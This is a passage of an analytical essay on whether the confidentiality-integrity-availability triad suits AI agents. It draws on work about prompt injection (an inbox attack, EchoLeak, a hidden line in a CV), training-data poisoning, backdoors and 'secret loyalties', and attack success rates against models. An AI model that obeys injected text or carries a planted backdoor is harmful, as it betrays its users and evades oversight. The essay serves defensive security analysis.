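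Suppose the developer is training a model to tell cats from dogs, and it labels a new picture correctly with probability $p$. Now swap the labels in the training data one picture at a time, so that cats become "dogs" and dogs become "cats". Each swap changes a single training item. It can therefore change the model's answer on a new picture with probability at most $2\varepsilon$, because otherwise the attacker could use that answer to work out which item was in the data. After all $n$ swaps, the model has learned the reversed names equally well, so it gives the *original* label with probability only $1 - p$. The total change is at most $n$ steps of $2\varepsilon$ each:

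$$p - (1 - p) \leq 2n\varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \leq \tfrac{1}{2} + n\varepsilon$$

Cryptographers normally want $\varepsilon$ to be small enough that $n\varepsilon$ is close to zero. In that case $p$ is barely above one half, and the model does little better than chance. A model that learns from its data has to depend on that data, and enough tiny dependences add up to something an attacker could in principle detect.

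The paper concludes that existing approaches to training-data confidentiality "fundamentally conflict" with completeness, which is broader than what the proof shows. With 10,000 pictures, the inequality allows 95% accuracy as long as $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.000045. At that value, an attacker would guess correctly 50.0045% of the time, which most people whose pictures were in the data could accept. The inequality doesn't guarantee that such a model exists. The proof rules out secrecy of cryptographic strength for *every* item, including items that nobody wanted to keep secret.

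Developers can limit protection to the data that needs it. They can remove private data before training, treat it differently during training, or count a result as a failure under $\phi$ if it reveals private data. As Villa and colleagues point out, each option requires someone to identify which information is confidential, and that is another classification problem.

### Putting integrity first

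In *The Age of Integrity*, Schneier (2025) distinguishes a narrow sense of integrity from a broad one. In the narrow sense, data has integrity if nobody has tampered with it. A murderer who deletes an allergy from a patient's medical record attacks integrity in this sense. In the broad sense, data has to be correct from collection to deletion, through every use and change. Under this definition, honest mistakes count as breaches, and so does a system's failure to guarantee accuracy, even if nobody exploits it.

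Schneier thinks most attacks on AI systems are attacks on integrity. Examples include prompt injection and a small sticker that makes a self-driving car misread a road sign. In both, the model fails to distinguish legitimate from malicious input. In *AI and Trust*, Schneier (2025) accepts that trusting AI raises confidentiality problems, but considers it "much more an integrity problem".

EchoLeak supports this ranking, because an attacker with that much influence over Copilot might have falsified a report instead of leaking data. Protecting the assistant's judgement could prevent several consequences of such an attack, while a defender who looked only for leaks would be watching for just one.

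The broad sense covers a great deal, so Ottenheimer and Schneier (2025), in *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*, divide it into four kinds:

| Kind of integrity | Requirement | Example of failure | Recommended protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The data entering a system is genuine and of good quality | One mistaken command set off Facebook's global outage in 2021 | Authenticated sources, signed sensor data, several channels to compare |
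| Processing | The system turns inputs into outputs correctly | A control-room process failed to refresh in the US–Canada blackout of 2003 | Formal verification of algorithms, cryptographic protection of models, monitoring |
| Storage | Information stays correct while stored or in transit | A corrupted database file halted departing US flights in 2023 | Records that reveal tampering, distributed copies, backups |
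| Contextual | Information flows according to the norms of its setting | A smart speaker uses family conversations to build advertising profiles | Limits on how organisations use data, enforced rules on its flow |

### An attacker inside the decision loop

Barath Raghavan and Schneier apply this way of thinking to agents in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025). The OODA loop comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described how a fighter pilot repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts. An agent similarly reads its inputs, interprets them in light of its training and context, chooses a step, and carries it out through a tool.

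Pilots spoke of getting inside an adversary's loop, which meant acting before the adversary could react to the last move. With an agent, the attacker can get inside more literally, by writing what the agent observes. Raghavan and Schneier describe ways to interfere at each step:

- **Observe.** An attacker can place hostile text in an email, or a sticker on a sign.
- **Orient.** Poisoned training data can distort how the model interprets what it reads, months before anyone deploys it.
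- **Decide.** Tampering during fine-tuning, a later round of training, can lead a model to prefer malicious sources.
- **Act.** A tool that claims to submit a database query may actually copy the whole database to a stranger, and the model can check only that its own request has the right form.

The damage can also carry over from one pass through the loop to the next. If an application summarises a long conversation, the summary may preserve an injected instruction. Deleting the conversation would remove the instruction, but the user would lose everything else in it.

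Raghavan and Schneier conclude that an agent can be fast, smart or secure, but only two of the three at once. A fast, smart agent has no time to verify its inputs. A smart, secure agent has to wait while something other than AI checks everything. A fast, secure agent has to use a model with deliberately limited abilities. They want "semantic integrity", which would cover how a system interprets data as well as the data itself, but they do not know how to achieve it. They also doubt whether the present architecture allows integrity at all.

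The trilemma is a useful warning, but it is asserted more than argued for. Suppose ordinary code stops the email assistant from sending files to anyone outside the user's contacts. The check takes almost no time and does not require a less capable model, but sending a file to a new client now takes an extra step. In this case, at least, the tradeoff is mainly between security and what the whole system may do.

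Raghavan and Schneier also write that nobody can build reliable systems on unreliable foundations, but in the same essay they credit replication with keeping systems available when parts fail. A better argument would be that replication works because the parts mostly fail at different times. The same malicious email could make ten copies of one model fail together, so adding copies would protect against such emails much less than it protects against faulty disks.

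SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026) reports a talk that Schneier gave to security professionals in San Francisco that March. He called for familiar measures, such as authenticating sources and giving programs no more privilege than they need, and for a hard separation between content and command in AI systems. That separation would stop the inbox attack, since the stranger's email would count as content whatever it contained. But David C argues that a language model cannot guarantee this separation. Developers would have to find a way to train it into the model or build it into the software around the model.

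### A narrower integrity for models

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) also keep the triad and think integrity is its neglected part, but they define integrity much more narrowly. They say an AI system has integrity if it is free from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise its behaviour. They are concerned with the model's weights, its training data and the computers that train and run it.

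Banerjee and Aarne distinguish *sabotage*, which makes a model less capable, from *subversion*, which makes it serve the attacker. The simplest form of subversion is a political bias, which evaluators can detect by asking many political questions. A *backdoor* is harder to find because the model behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a phrase or a visual marker. They imagine a coding assistant that introduces subtle flaws only when it recognises American software. The most serious case is a *secret loyalty*, in which a model schemes for the attacker without needing a trigger. When they wrote, they thought models were not yet capable of this but might be soon.

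The main way to tamper with a model is through its training data. Anthropic researchers used just 250 malicious documents to plant backdoors in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Banerjee and Aarne, who cite this work, take it to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size, though 13 billion parameters is small compared with leading models. An outsider can put such documents on the public web and hope that a developer collects them. Poisoning the later rounds of training usually requires an insider, because most of that data is private.

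The defences follow fairly directly from the definition. Developers should control access to their training systems, record where data came from, and examine both the behaviour and the weights of the finished model. They should also monitor the model in use, in case the other defences miss something. Some of the oldest integrity tools still work. For example, a checksum will reveal the change if an attacker swaps the real weights for a poisoned copy. It won't help if the model learned from poisoned documents. The report describes one poisoning method that got past a filtering model even when its operators told it exactly how the attack worked.

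This version of integrity therefore gives a defender clear things to protect and ways to protect them. But it does not cover the inbox attack, which leaves the weights, training data and computers unchanged.

### If integrity means correctness

Schneier's broader sense of integrity covers the inbox attack. SC Media quotes him as saying that integrity "is about being correct". If that is the definition, the label fits nearly every failure, as in the booking-service case, so it can't help anyone choose a defence.

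Ottenheimer and Schneier's examples make this objection hard to dismiss. Their list of integrity failures includes the loss of a Mars probe because one program used pounds where another expected newtons, Russia's attack on the software company SolarWinds, and an image generator that kept depicting chief executives as white men. It also includes a ChatGPT bug that showed users other people's conversations, which most specialists would call a breach of confidentiality, and Facebook's outage, which was a loss of availability. If a defender of the triad used "integrity" this broadly, the term would cover the other two properties as well, and the triad would remain only in name.

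Schneier defends including accidents in security. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. No attacker was involved, but Schneier argued in the San Francisco talk that failures causing such widespread harm are security failures. However, testing a program on typical inputs can make accidents rare without doing much to stop an attacker, who will look for an input that nobody tested. Villa and colleagues separate the two by measuring ordinary failures through completeness and counting only additional failures as the attacker's advantage.

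This argument is much older than language models. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity* (Ruthberg and Polk, 1989) describes a meeting at which 66 specialists failed to agree on a definition of integrity. An official glossary from 1976 had required computer data to match its source documents, which the participants found too narrow for machines that process and restructure data. Marvin Schaefer wanted to treat integrity as the correctness of data. A discussion paper by Robert Courtney proposed that data has integrity when its quality meets the user's expectations, but several participants objected that integrity comes in degrees.

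Two other participants, Maria Pozzo and Steve Crocker, distinguished integrity from general correctness. They proposed specifying which data a program may change, then checking that the program stays within those limits. This is easier than proving that the program does its whole job correctly. For example, you can require a text editor to change only the file its user has opened, without defining good editing. The rule would stop the editor from spreading a virus to other programs, but would still allow a spelling mistake.

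In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson proposed a model in which users may change important data only through certified programs, which must leave the records in a valid state. For example, a program that moves money between two accounts must add to one exactly what it takes from the other. The model also specifies which user may run which program on which data. A bank could build a system from these rules even though Clark and Wilson did not settle what integrity means in general.

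Defenders of the triad can reply to the main objection in the same way. A broad term can be useful if it is divided into precise parts, as Ottenheimer and Schneier try to do with their four kinds of integrity. An engineer who learns that a plane's sensor has sent false readings can classify this as an input failure and add a second sensor for comparison. A corrupted database is a storage failure and calls for a backup. In cases like these, the subtypes provide the guidance that the broad term lacks.

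These protections work less well for prompt injection, which Ottenheimer and Schneier classify as an input failure. Authenticating the source would help no more than a signature on the CV would. Comparing several channels would not help either, because there is no second copy of the stranger's email to compare it with. The failure arguably belongs under processing, because the message arrived intact and the model misread it. The recommended protections would then include formal verification of the algorithm. Engineers can verify the code that runs a model, but they cannot verify that its weights will make it interpret every possible email correctly.

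Input, processing and storage integrity are integrity applied at different stages, not new properties. At the 1989 workshop, Nander Brown had already divided integrity into data, processing, software and systems integrity. Dividing it this way helps an engineer find where something went wrong, whether or not AI is involved.

Contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, differs from integrity in the triad because it concerns whether a flow of information suits its setting. A patient's diagnosis can appropriately pass to a specialist but not to an employer, though it is equally accurate in both places. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, also describe it as a theory about sharing information in line with privacy norms, and complain that researchers apply it to language models without adopting its basic principles.

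Schneier (2026), in *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*, presents contextual integrity as part of the integrity problem, but the two studies he quotes both measure disclosure. One of them, CIMemories, gave models invented user profiles with over 100 personal details each, then set tasks for which some details were relevant and others were inappropriate to share. As the number of tasks rose from 1 to 40, the share of details that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrongly revealed rose from 0.1% to 9.6%. It reached 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times. Asking models to respect privacy made them share everything or nothing. The other study trained models to reason about what to disclose, using only 700 synthetic examples, and substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure. Both studies are useful work on confidentiality, though they apply a more demanding standard than keeping a file from people without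 permission to open it.

The four subtypes do not include the hard separation of content and command, the requirement that bears most directly on prompt injection. An email can be genuine, accurate and properly stored without being authorised to instruct the assistant, so this separation looks like a new property being called integrity. A March 2025 column by Schneier and Ottenheimer, excerpted in Schneier on Security's *Essays in the Category "Integrity"*, comes no closer to including it. The column calls the prevention of unauthorised changes "the security angle", then extends integrity to accuracy, completeness and quality.

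But the idea has a precedent within the triad. Biba's 1977 model restricted what could influence a trusted process, whether or not the data was accurate. A defender of the triad can fairly claim that integrity once included the rule that prompt injection breaks, and that the official definitions later left it out. Applied strictly, though, Biba's rule would forbid a trusted assistant to read a stranger's email. By 1989, according to Ruthberg and Polk, most specialists had decided that the military-style access controls then used to enforce Biba's rules did not suit commercial systems. An email assistant needs a more permissive rule that lets it read the message but limits what the message can make it do. Researchers still have to write that rule, even if they call it integrity, as one proposal with four integrity properties for agents does.

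## The case for adding properties to the triad

Researchers who think the triad is missing a property can either broaden the definition of integrity to cover it or add it as a separate property. Several recent proposals for AI systems add properties. Donn Parker, who studied computer crime, set a precedent for this in 1998 when he expanded the triad to six elements.

### Parker's six elements

Parker kept confidentiality, integrity and availability and added three more:

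- **Possession or control.** A thief steals a sealed envelope containing a bank card and its PIN. Nobody has read the PIN yet, but the thief can open the envelope at any time.
- **Authenticity.** Information should be genuine and match reality. A forged invoice lacks authenticity even if it arrives exactly as the forger wrote it.
- **Utility.** Someone encrypts a file and then loses the key. The data is still there, secret and unaltered, but nobody can use it.

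Parker narrowed integrity to make room for the properties he added to the triad. Under his definition, information has integrity if it is whole and unimpaired, even if it is incorrect, and correctness belongs under authenticity. He meant the six elements to be atomic, so that none breaks down into simpler ones, and not to overlap. In *Toward a New Framework for Information Security*, Parker gives each element its own loss scenario and calls the triad an inadequate account of what security practitioners do.

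Practitioners disagree about how much Parker's three additions overlap with the triad. Caute_cautim (2020), in *The Parkerian Hexad*, asked members of a forum run by ISC2, a body that certifies security professionals, what they thought of the scheme. One replied that all three additions repeat the triad, because stolen data is a loss of confidentiality, authenticity is integrity with some fine tuning, and data without its key is no longer available. Another preferred Parker's list, partly because a company that stores its data in the cloud should ask whether the provider could lock it out. A third said, perhaps not entirely seriously, that even the triad was too long because integrity is a special case of availability.

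The same flexibility helps explain why the triad outlasted its rival. In *The CIA Strikes Back*, Samonas and Coss (2014) expect the triad to remain the main framework in practice because its three properties can be read broadly enough to cover the additions that scholars propose. The triad is also easier to teach. One forum member pointed out that it usually appears in the first chapter of a textbook, where six categories with disputed boundaries would be inconvenient.

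Authenticity has gained wider acceptance than Parker's other additions. Two European Union laws, DORA for financial firms and NIS2 for important services such as energy and transport, list it beside the original three properties. Help Net Security's *A humble proposal* quotes both laws and recommends adding non-repudiation as a fifth. In its example, an employee changes a supplier's bank details and the company pays the wrong account. The employee denies making the change, and the company's investigators cannot prove who did.

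### A test for an added property

One way to judge a proposed property is to look for a failure that violates it but leaves confidentiality, integrity and availability intact. If there is no such failure, the triad already covers the property, though naming it separately may still be a helpful reminder.

Possession covers a loss that the triad misses. If a thief takes one of a company's two encrypted backup disks, the company still has the other disk and nobody has read or altered the data, but the thief can now spend as long as they like trying to break the encryption. Availability already covers utility, because ISO defines availability as being "accessible and usable", and an encrypted file is not usable without its key.

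Whether authenticity adds anything to the triad depends on how integrity is defined. A forged invoice is inaccurate, so it fails ISO's definition of integrity, but it satisfies a definition that only forbids unauthorised alteration. Under the American statute the question does not arise, because integrity includes both authenticity and non-repudiation. In the case of the bank details, Help Net Security itself says that the lack of authenticity damaged integrity. That example better supports adding non-repudiation, because even if the new bank details had been correct, the company still could not have proved who entered them.

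Every proposal below depends on how integrity is defined. Many additions can pass the test if integrity means only that nobody has tampered with the data, but none can if it means that a system does what it should. Anyone who proposes a fourth property therefore needs to say which definition of integrity they are using.

Control comes closer than Parker's other additions to describing prompt injection. Engineers who protect industrial machinery have extended the term to cover the ability to change a machine's settings and to see how the machine responds, so losing either ability violates control. Under this definition, the inbox attack violates control before any file leaves. But the user wants every email to have some influence on a summary of the inbox, and a designer can't use the definition to decide how much influence is too much.

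### Trust and Autonomy

The most explicit extension of the triad for AI systems comes from *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (2025), by Aydin, an independent researcher. The paper covers attacks on a system's reasoning through inputs it is supposed to accept. In one example, an attacker feeds biased information to a financial model over many interactions until its analysis shifts. Access controls and encryption continue to work throughout, and the system appears normal.

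Aydin first reinterprets the three old properties. Cognitive confidentiality covers what an outsider can infer about a model from its pattern of answers. Cognitive integrity means that the model's reasoning stays accurate when someone gives it inputs designed to corrupt it. Cognitive availability means that its answers stay good enough to use, so flooding a model with irrelevant text can violate it even if the model never stops responding. The two additions are:

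- **Trust**, which is justified confidence in what an AI system claims when someone may be trying to manipulate it. To support it, developers should make claims traceable to their sources, have the system report its uncertainty accurately, and check claims through a separate channel.
- **Autonomy**, which means that people keep their independent judgement when they use the system. The recommended support is an interface that makes people pause and confirm.

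Trust is difficult to separate from integrity. The main example is a model that invents a citation, but an invented citation is inaccurate, so it already violates integrity as ISO defines it, and probably cognitive integrity too. A better example would be an assistant that gives a nurse the correct dose of a drug without a source, in the same confident tone it uses when it is wrong. The answer is accurate, private and prompt, but the nurse has no good reason to believe it, so trust passes the test in this case. It adds something close to *provenance*, the record of where information came from, to the triad.

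Autonomy is easier to justify as an addition to the triad. Suppose a supplier's email causes a purchasing assistant to present three accurate quotes with that supplier's deadline, which is real, in red at the top. The manager approves that supplier's quote without looking at the others. The supplier has steered the manager's decision through presentation alone, since all the figures are correct and none are missing.

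Gladden (2017), in *An Axiology of Information Security for Futuristic Neuroprostheses*, had already argued for protecting the agency of people who use devices connected to the brain. According to Gladden, the triad is based on the assumption that a computer is a tool for carrying out its user's wishes, so securing the tool is enough to serve the user. A future implant might break this assumption by suppressing its user's memory of a decision, even if the implant's own data remained secret, accurate and available.

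Autonomy is difficult to protect because advertisers, colleagues and friends also influence decisions by the way they present things. A security team protecting people's judgement needs a way to distinguish an attack from ordinary persuasion. A confirmation screen does not provide one, and the manager in the example might click through it.

Aydin supports Autonomy with a study of 151 people. A three-minute lesson in the "Think First, Verify Always" routine improved their security-related decisions by 7.87 percentage points overall. This is encouraging evidence that people can learn to question what an AI system tells them. It is weak evidence that Autonomy is a separate property, because people who check claims more carefully will also catch more false ones. Integrity was one of the areas where participants improved most, with a relative gain of 25.3%.

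### What the risk scores measure

In the second study, Aydin ran 12,180 trials on seven models, covering seven weaknesses. The study compared the models' normal behaviour with their behaviour under attack, first without a defence and then with one based on the same verification routine. The attack success rates and defence effects below are medians across the models, and the risk scores run from 0 to 10.

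| Weakness | What goes wrong | Attack success | Effect of defence on attack success | Inherent risk | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority hallucination | The model invents citations | 93.1% | None | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Context poisoning | Biased text gradually shifts its position | 86.7% | 8% lower | 8.9 | 8.2 |
| Goal misalignment | Conflicting goals spoil its decision | 66.7% | None | 5.7 | 5.7 |
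| Identity confusion | It adopts a role that overrides its limits | 21.7% | 100% lower | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Source interference | It accepts a planted error as fact | 55.9% | 32% higher | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| Cognitive overflow | Irrelevant text hides what matters | 93.3% | 67% lower | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| Attention hijacking | Emotional framing changes its advice | 94.4% | 2% lower | 9.6 | 9.4 |

The most useful finding concerns the defences. Aydin measures a defence by the share of successful attacks it removes:

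$$\eta = 1 - \frac{\text{attack success rate with the defence}}{\text{attack success rate without it}}$$

A negative value means that the defence made things worse. Aydin reports results for individual models ranging from a 96% reduction in attention hijacking to a 135% increase in source interference, though the table shows a larger reduction, 100%, for identity confusion. After a 135% increase, a model that had accepted planted errors in 30% of trials would accept them in about 70%. The prompts that backfired told the model to verify its information, much the same advice that helped the human participants. The typical defence helped a lot in only two of the seven categories, so a developer has good reason to test a defence on the particular model before relying on it.

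The risk scores are harder to defend. Each one starts from a raw value $x$, which the formula then rescales:

$$x = E \times I \times \kappa, \qquad \text{inherent risk} = 10 \times \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

Here $E$ is the median attack success rate, $I$ is the impact of a successful attack, and $\kappa$ is the 75th-percentile success rate across the models divided by the median. The subscripts mark the lowest and highest raw values among the seven weaknesses. For authority hallucination, $E$ is 0.931, $I$ is 1 and $\kappa$ is 1.019, which gives a raw value of 0.949. The lowest raw value is 0.234 and the highest is 0.999, so the score is

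$$10 \times \frac{0.949 - 0.234}{0.999 - 0.234} \approx 9.3$$

Identity confusion has the lowest value, so its score is $10 \times (0.234 - 0.234)/0.765$, or zero, although 21.7% of the attacks succeeded. The weakness with the lowest value will always score zero, however dangerous it is. Its residual risk is also zero, because that is the inherent risk multiplied by $1 - \eta$. The defence against identity confusion did work in these trials, but the residual risk would have been zero even if the defence had failed completely.

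The scores also can't show whether models are getting safer. If every attack succeeded half as often, the raw values and the gap between the lowest and highest would both halve, so every inherent score would stay the same. Yet Aydin uses the residual scores to suggest when an organisation may deploy a system. Anything above 9 would need further controls first, though the thresholds are only illustrative. Multiplying the raw value by ten would avoid both problems and give identity confusion a score of 2.3.

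Aydin also sets the impact to 1 for every weakness, so an invented citation counts as much as a model that abandons its limits. $\kappa$ divides by the median that $E$ supplies, so the median cancels out, leaving only the 75th-percentile success rate. The study is therefore best read as a set of attack success rates, which do not cover the inbox attack because Aydin did not test hostile text in retrieved documents.

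### Contextual security

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, the March 2026 survey, adds just one property to the triad, *contextual security*, which requires an agent's context to stay aligned with the task its user intended. The property governs which text may enter the context, including the system prompt, the user's goal, tool descriptions and retrieved documents, and which text takes priority. Under it, an assistant could admit the stranger's email as something to summarise but could not let it take priority over the user's request.

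The idea comes from contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which describes a flow of information by five features: who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. A diagnosis that reaches the patient's employer has gone to the wrong recipient. If a doctor sells the diagnosis to a medical researcher, the terms are wrong even if the recipient is acceptable.

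A system called AirGapAgent applies the theory to agents by giving each one only the information relevant to its current task. For example, an agent booking a restaurant table could see the user's diary but not their medical records.

Contextual security extends contextual integrity from whether information may reach someone to what a piece of text should be allowed to make an agent do once it has reached the model. The extension makes sense, but it loses some of the support that contextual integrity gets from established norms. Medicine has developed norms over a long time about who may learn a diagnosis, whereas hardly any exist about what an email may make an assistant do, and people dispute who should set them. The survey acknowledges that open-ended inputs and varied environments make the norms harder to define for agents.

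Contextual security has a good chance of passing the test because, in the inbox attack, the email overrides the user's request before any file has leaked or changed. If integrity is defined narrowly, this kind of failure counts under the test.

The survey, however, defines integrity broadly enough to cover the use of malicious instructions to manipulate an agent into unintended actions. It sorts six of its seven security risks under the three old properties and none under contextual security. The remaining risk, exposure to many untrusted interfaces, is more an opportunity for attack than a harm. On the survey's own definitions, contextual security seems to add nothing to the classification.

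Contextual security is more useful than integrity for choosing a defence. An engineer who wants to protect integrity might start with checksums and signatures, while contextual security leads more directly to rules about which text may influence which action. The survey cites two examples, Conseca and Progent, which check an agent's tool calls against policies that depend on the context.

### Properties for generated information

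*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) notes that organisations usually govern a record by giving it an owner, a location and a date for deletion. A model's answer has none of these when it first appears, and the same question may produce a different answer next time. The paper proposes that an answer becomes a record once someone stores it outside the session, sends it to a person or system that didn't request it, or relies on it for a decision.

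They first restate the triad for this kind of information, listing nine areas that need new controls. For example, confidentiality has to cover training data that a model may reveal, and integrity has to cover invented facts. Availability can also fail without an outage, when an overloaded system quietly switches to a smaller model or stops retrieving documents and gives users worse answers.

Their opening example doesn't need a new property, because it is a breach of confidentiality by a new method. In April 2023, engineers at Samsung pasted secret semiconductor source code into a public chatbot to have it checked. Nobody broke in or stole a password, but the company's secrets reached an outside firm.

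Darapaneni and colleagues then add authenticity, non-repudiation and accountability. Authenticity here means that people can identify synthetic output as synthetic, for instance through a watermark. It passes the test, because a letter can be accurate, properly shared and easy to obtain while its readers wrongly believe that a person wrote it. But the word now has at least three meanings. Parker's authenticity concerns whether information is true and genuine, Help Net Security's definition also requires a verified source, and Darapaneni and colleagues' definition concerns whether a machine produced the information. A watermarked letter could meet the third definition and still be false and come from an impostor.

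Non-repudiation again passes, and the book's running example of an insurance company shows why it matters. A policyholder claims that the company's assistant told an employee the damage was covered. To settle the dispute, the company has to know which policy documents the assistant retrieved, which version of the system prompt it used and whether anyone reviewed the answer. Even if the answer was correct, the company couldn't get this information from an ordinary performance log, which records only how long the request took and how many tokens it used.

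Darapaneni and colleagues recommend a fuller record that also lists the sources of the instructions behind each answer. This would not stop an injected instruction, but it could help an investigator find one afterwards. It might be particularly valuable after an attack like ShadowLeak, which could leave the victim's organisation with no trace of the stolen data. However, the record is also a new store of personal information that someone could steal. To reduce this risk, the book suggests keeping fingerprints of most texts and storing the full content only when an answer becomes a record or a decision needs review.

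Accountability means that someone is responsible at each stage, from the company that provides the model to the one that deploys it. An answer could satisfy the whole triad and still leave an injured customer with nobody to hold responsible. But engineers can't create accountability through software alone, because contracts and laws assign it.

### Dividing the triad more finely

Another approach is to replace broad properties with narrow ones. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, survey confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect programs and data even from the company that runs the machine. They want to avoid using words like "integrity" and "trust" too loosely, so they define nine goals:

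- **Secrecy:** input confidentiality, model confidentiality, memory confidentiality, and resistance to side channels, which are leaks through clues such as timing.
- **Correct operation:** execution integrity (the intended code is running) and tool-call integrity (nobody running the infrastructure has altered a tool call, and the system releases it only under the intended policy).
- **Origin and time:** message authenticity, provenance, and freshness, which means that a message or piece of evidence is current.

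The grouping is for convenience and does not come from the survey. The nine goals do not include availability, perhaps because a cloud operator can always switch off its own machine.

Freshness is the clearest example of a property that can fail while confidentiality, integrity and availability all hold. Suppose one agent sends another a genuine approval for a payment. A week later, an attacker who controls the network sends the same message again, and the second agent pays twice. The attacker did not need to read or change the message, and every system remained available. A known remedy is to include a unique number in each approval so that the second agent can reject repeats.

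Narrow goals are easier to check, but they may leave gaps between them. In the inbox attack, the intended code runs, the mail server's message really comes from the mail server, and nobody alters the tool call on its way out. Only tool-call integrity is likely to prevent the files from being sent, and only if someone has written a policy against sending them. Forough and colleagues accept this limit and describe their goals as deliberately narrower than the full safety of an agent.

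### Where a list should stop

Lists of security properties have no obvious end. Gladden collected the goals researchers had suggested for medical implants and found reliability, convenience, dignity, free will, aesthetics, and sensitivity to cultural and historical associations. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI adds misuse to the attacker's goals. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* avoids lengthening the triad only by adding properties to a different list, in which security is one of six dimensions of trustworthiness, alongside safety, privacy, explainability, fairness and accountability.

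The test used so far would admit aesthetics, because an implant can be ugly while its data stay confidential, accurate and available. A stricter test could also require that an attacker might plausibly cause the failure on purpose and that a defender can check whether the property holds. Freshness and possession would meet both requirements. Aesthetics would probably fail the first, and autonomy would probably fail the second, at least until someone finds a way to measure independent judgement. However, the stricter test would exclude pure accidents, which Schneier wants security to include.

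Lundgren and Möller object to added properties for a reason that no test of this kind can answer. They think the triad is also too strict. A bank's time lock keeps its contents secure by making them unavailable, even to the bank. In another of Lundgren and Möller's examples, an artwork like a set of fridge-magnet words invites anyone to rearrange it, so constant alteration doesn't make it insecure. If a system is secure only when it has every property on the list, a new property $X$ changes the definition from

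$$\text{secure} = C \wedge I \wedge A \quad\text{to}\quad \text{secure} = C \wedge I \wedge A \wedge X$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". The longer definition may exclude a system that the triad wrongly counts as secure. It can never admit the time lock, because a system that fails three conditions together will also fail four.

Lundgren and Möller make a similar point about an earlier proposal, by Dhillon and Backhouse, to add responsibility, integrity, trust and ethicality for the people in an organisation. A criminal gang, they note, may keep its information secure through fear and revenge, without any ethics. They argue that what counts as secure depends on who needs the information and for what, so no fixed list of properties can define it. They propose instead that something is secure for a stakeholder if every agent has "just the appropriate access" to every part of it.

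The objection is strong when the added properties are meant to define security, but much weaker when they are items on a checklist, because the user can skip any that don't apply. Lundgren and Möller are happy to keep the triad as a checklist. A new item is worth adding if it leads a defender to look for something they would otherwise have missed. Freshness does this for repeated approvals, and contextual security may do it for hostile emails.

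Lundgren and Möller's own definition fits the inbox attack well. The assistant's access to the user's files was appropriate until it read the stranger's message and began to act for the stranger, much as the imagined Snowden's access stopped being appropriate before he handed anything over. But Lundgren and Möller deliberately leave "appropriate" open-ended, so someone has to decide what it means in each case. For an email assistant, that means working out which files and actions the user's request calls for.

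## The case for a property that ties actions to the user's intent

In May 2026 Qu and colleagues proposed that an agent is secure when its actions faithfully reflect what its user asked for, a property they call *intent-to-execution integrity*. They argue that developers have layered filters, sandboxes and scanners without first defining what the whole stack should achieve, so nobody can tell which gaps remain.

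A definition of security for agents probably has to mention the user's request, because the action alone is not enough to identify an attack. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) examines AgentDojo and WASP, two test suites in which researchers plant hostile instructions for agents to find. One author went through all 45 planted tasks and found an ordinary reason why a user might request each one. Moving $30,000 in instalments of under $10,000 looks like a crime, but a house buyer might do it to stay within a daily transfer limit. Making an outsider the owner of a software project looks like a takeover, but a company might do it when bringing in a new technical lead. A defence that examines only the action can't distinguish an attack from a legitimate request, so it has to block both or allow both.

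### The compiler analogy

A compiler usually translates a program in several stages, and Qu and colleagues think an agent works similarly. It turns a request into a plan, the plan into tool calls, and the tool calls into operations on files and networks. Correctness has an exact definition for compilers, called semantic preservation, which requires the compiled program to behave as the original program prescribes. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with an end-to-end proof that it preserves semantics in this sense.

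The analogy shows why securing one stage is not enough. An agent can choose the right tool and still run a malicious copy of it. It can also run a legitimate, safely confined tool for a reason an attacker supplied.

The analogy is weaker at the starting point, the user's request. The definition of C fixes what a C program means, but nothing fixes what "tidy up my inbox" means, and two users might mean different things by it. CompCert's proof compares one formal object with another, while an agent's actions have to be compared with what the user had in mind.

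The property that Qu and colleagues propose is also weaker than compiler correctness. A compiler is incorrect if it mistranslates even a harmless program, but only failures that result from attacks violate their property. They present it as an ideal that no current system meets, but think it is still worth defining, much as researchers define correctness for whole programs although they can so far prove it only for fairly small ones.

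### Four properties

Qu and colleagues trace every threat to one of two sources, the untrusted data an agent reads and the untrusted tools it runs. Untrusted data can lead to harm in three ways. The agent may mistake it for an instruction, pass information to somewhere it should not go, or make a worse decision because of it. They define one property to block each of these routes and another for tools:

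- **Instruction integrity.** Every action must trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. The inbox attack violates this, because the order to forward the files came from a stranger. Users can delegate, so if someone tells an agent to follow a recipe on a website, the steps of the recipe count as authorised.
- **Data-flow integrity.** The data in a tool call must respect limits that depend on its provenance. The system marks sensitive data when the agent reads it, keeps the mark across sessions, and blocks calls that would send marked data to an unauthorised destination. Suppose a user asks an agent to debug a program and email a report to a teammate, and a line planted in a log file gets the program's secret settings added to the report. The user did ask for the email, and it goes to the right person, but it contains passwords.
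- **Judgment integrity.** The agent's decisions must follow from the user's objectives, and hostile text must not distort them. A shopping agent violates this if planted reviews lead it to buy a poor product, even if none of the reviews contains an order.
- **Tool integrity.** Every skill, plugin or script must do only what its documentation declares. Some of the ClawHavoc skills posed as trading tools and stole passwords from the user's browser.

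Only judgment integrity comes with a formula. Let $q$ be the user's request, $d$ the material the agent has to read, $\delta$ some text that an attacker adds to it, and $J$ the agent's decision. The property requires

$$J(q, d \oplus \delta) = J(q, d)$$

for every $\delta$ that is irrelevant to the task. In the CV attack, $q$ asks whether the candidate meets the job's requirements, $d$ is the honest CV and $\delta$ is the hidden sentence. The sentence gives the candidate no new qualifications, so the agent should reach the same decision with or without it.

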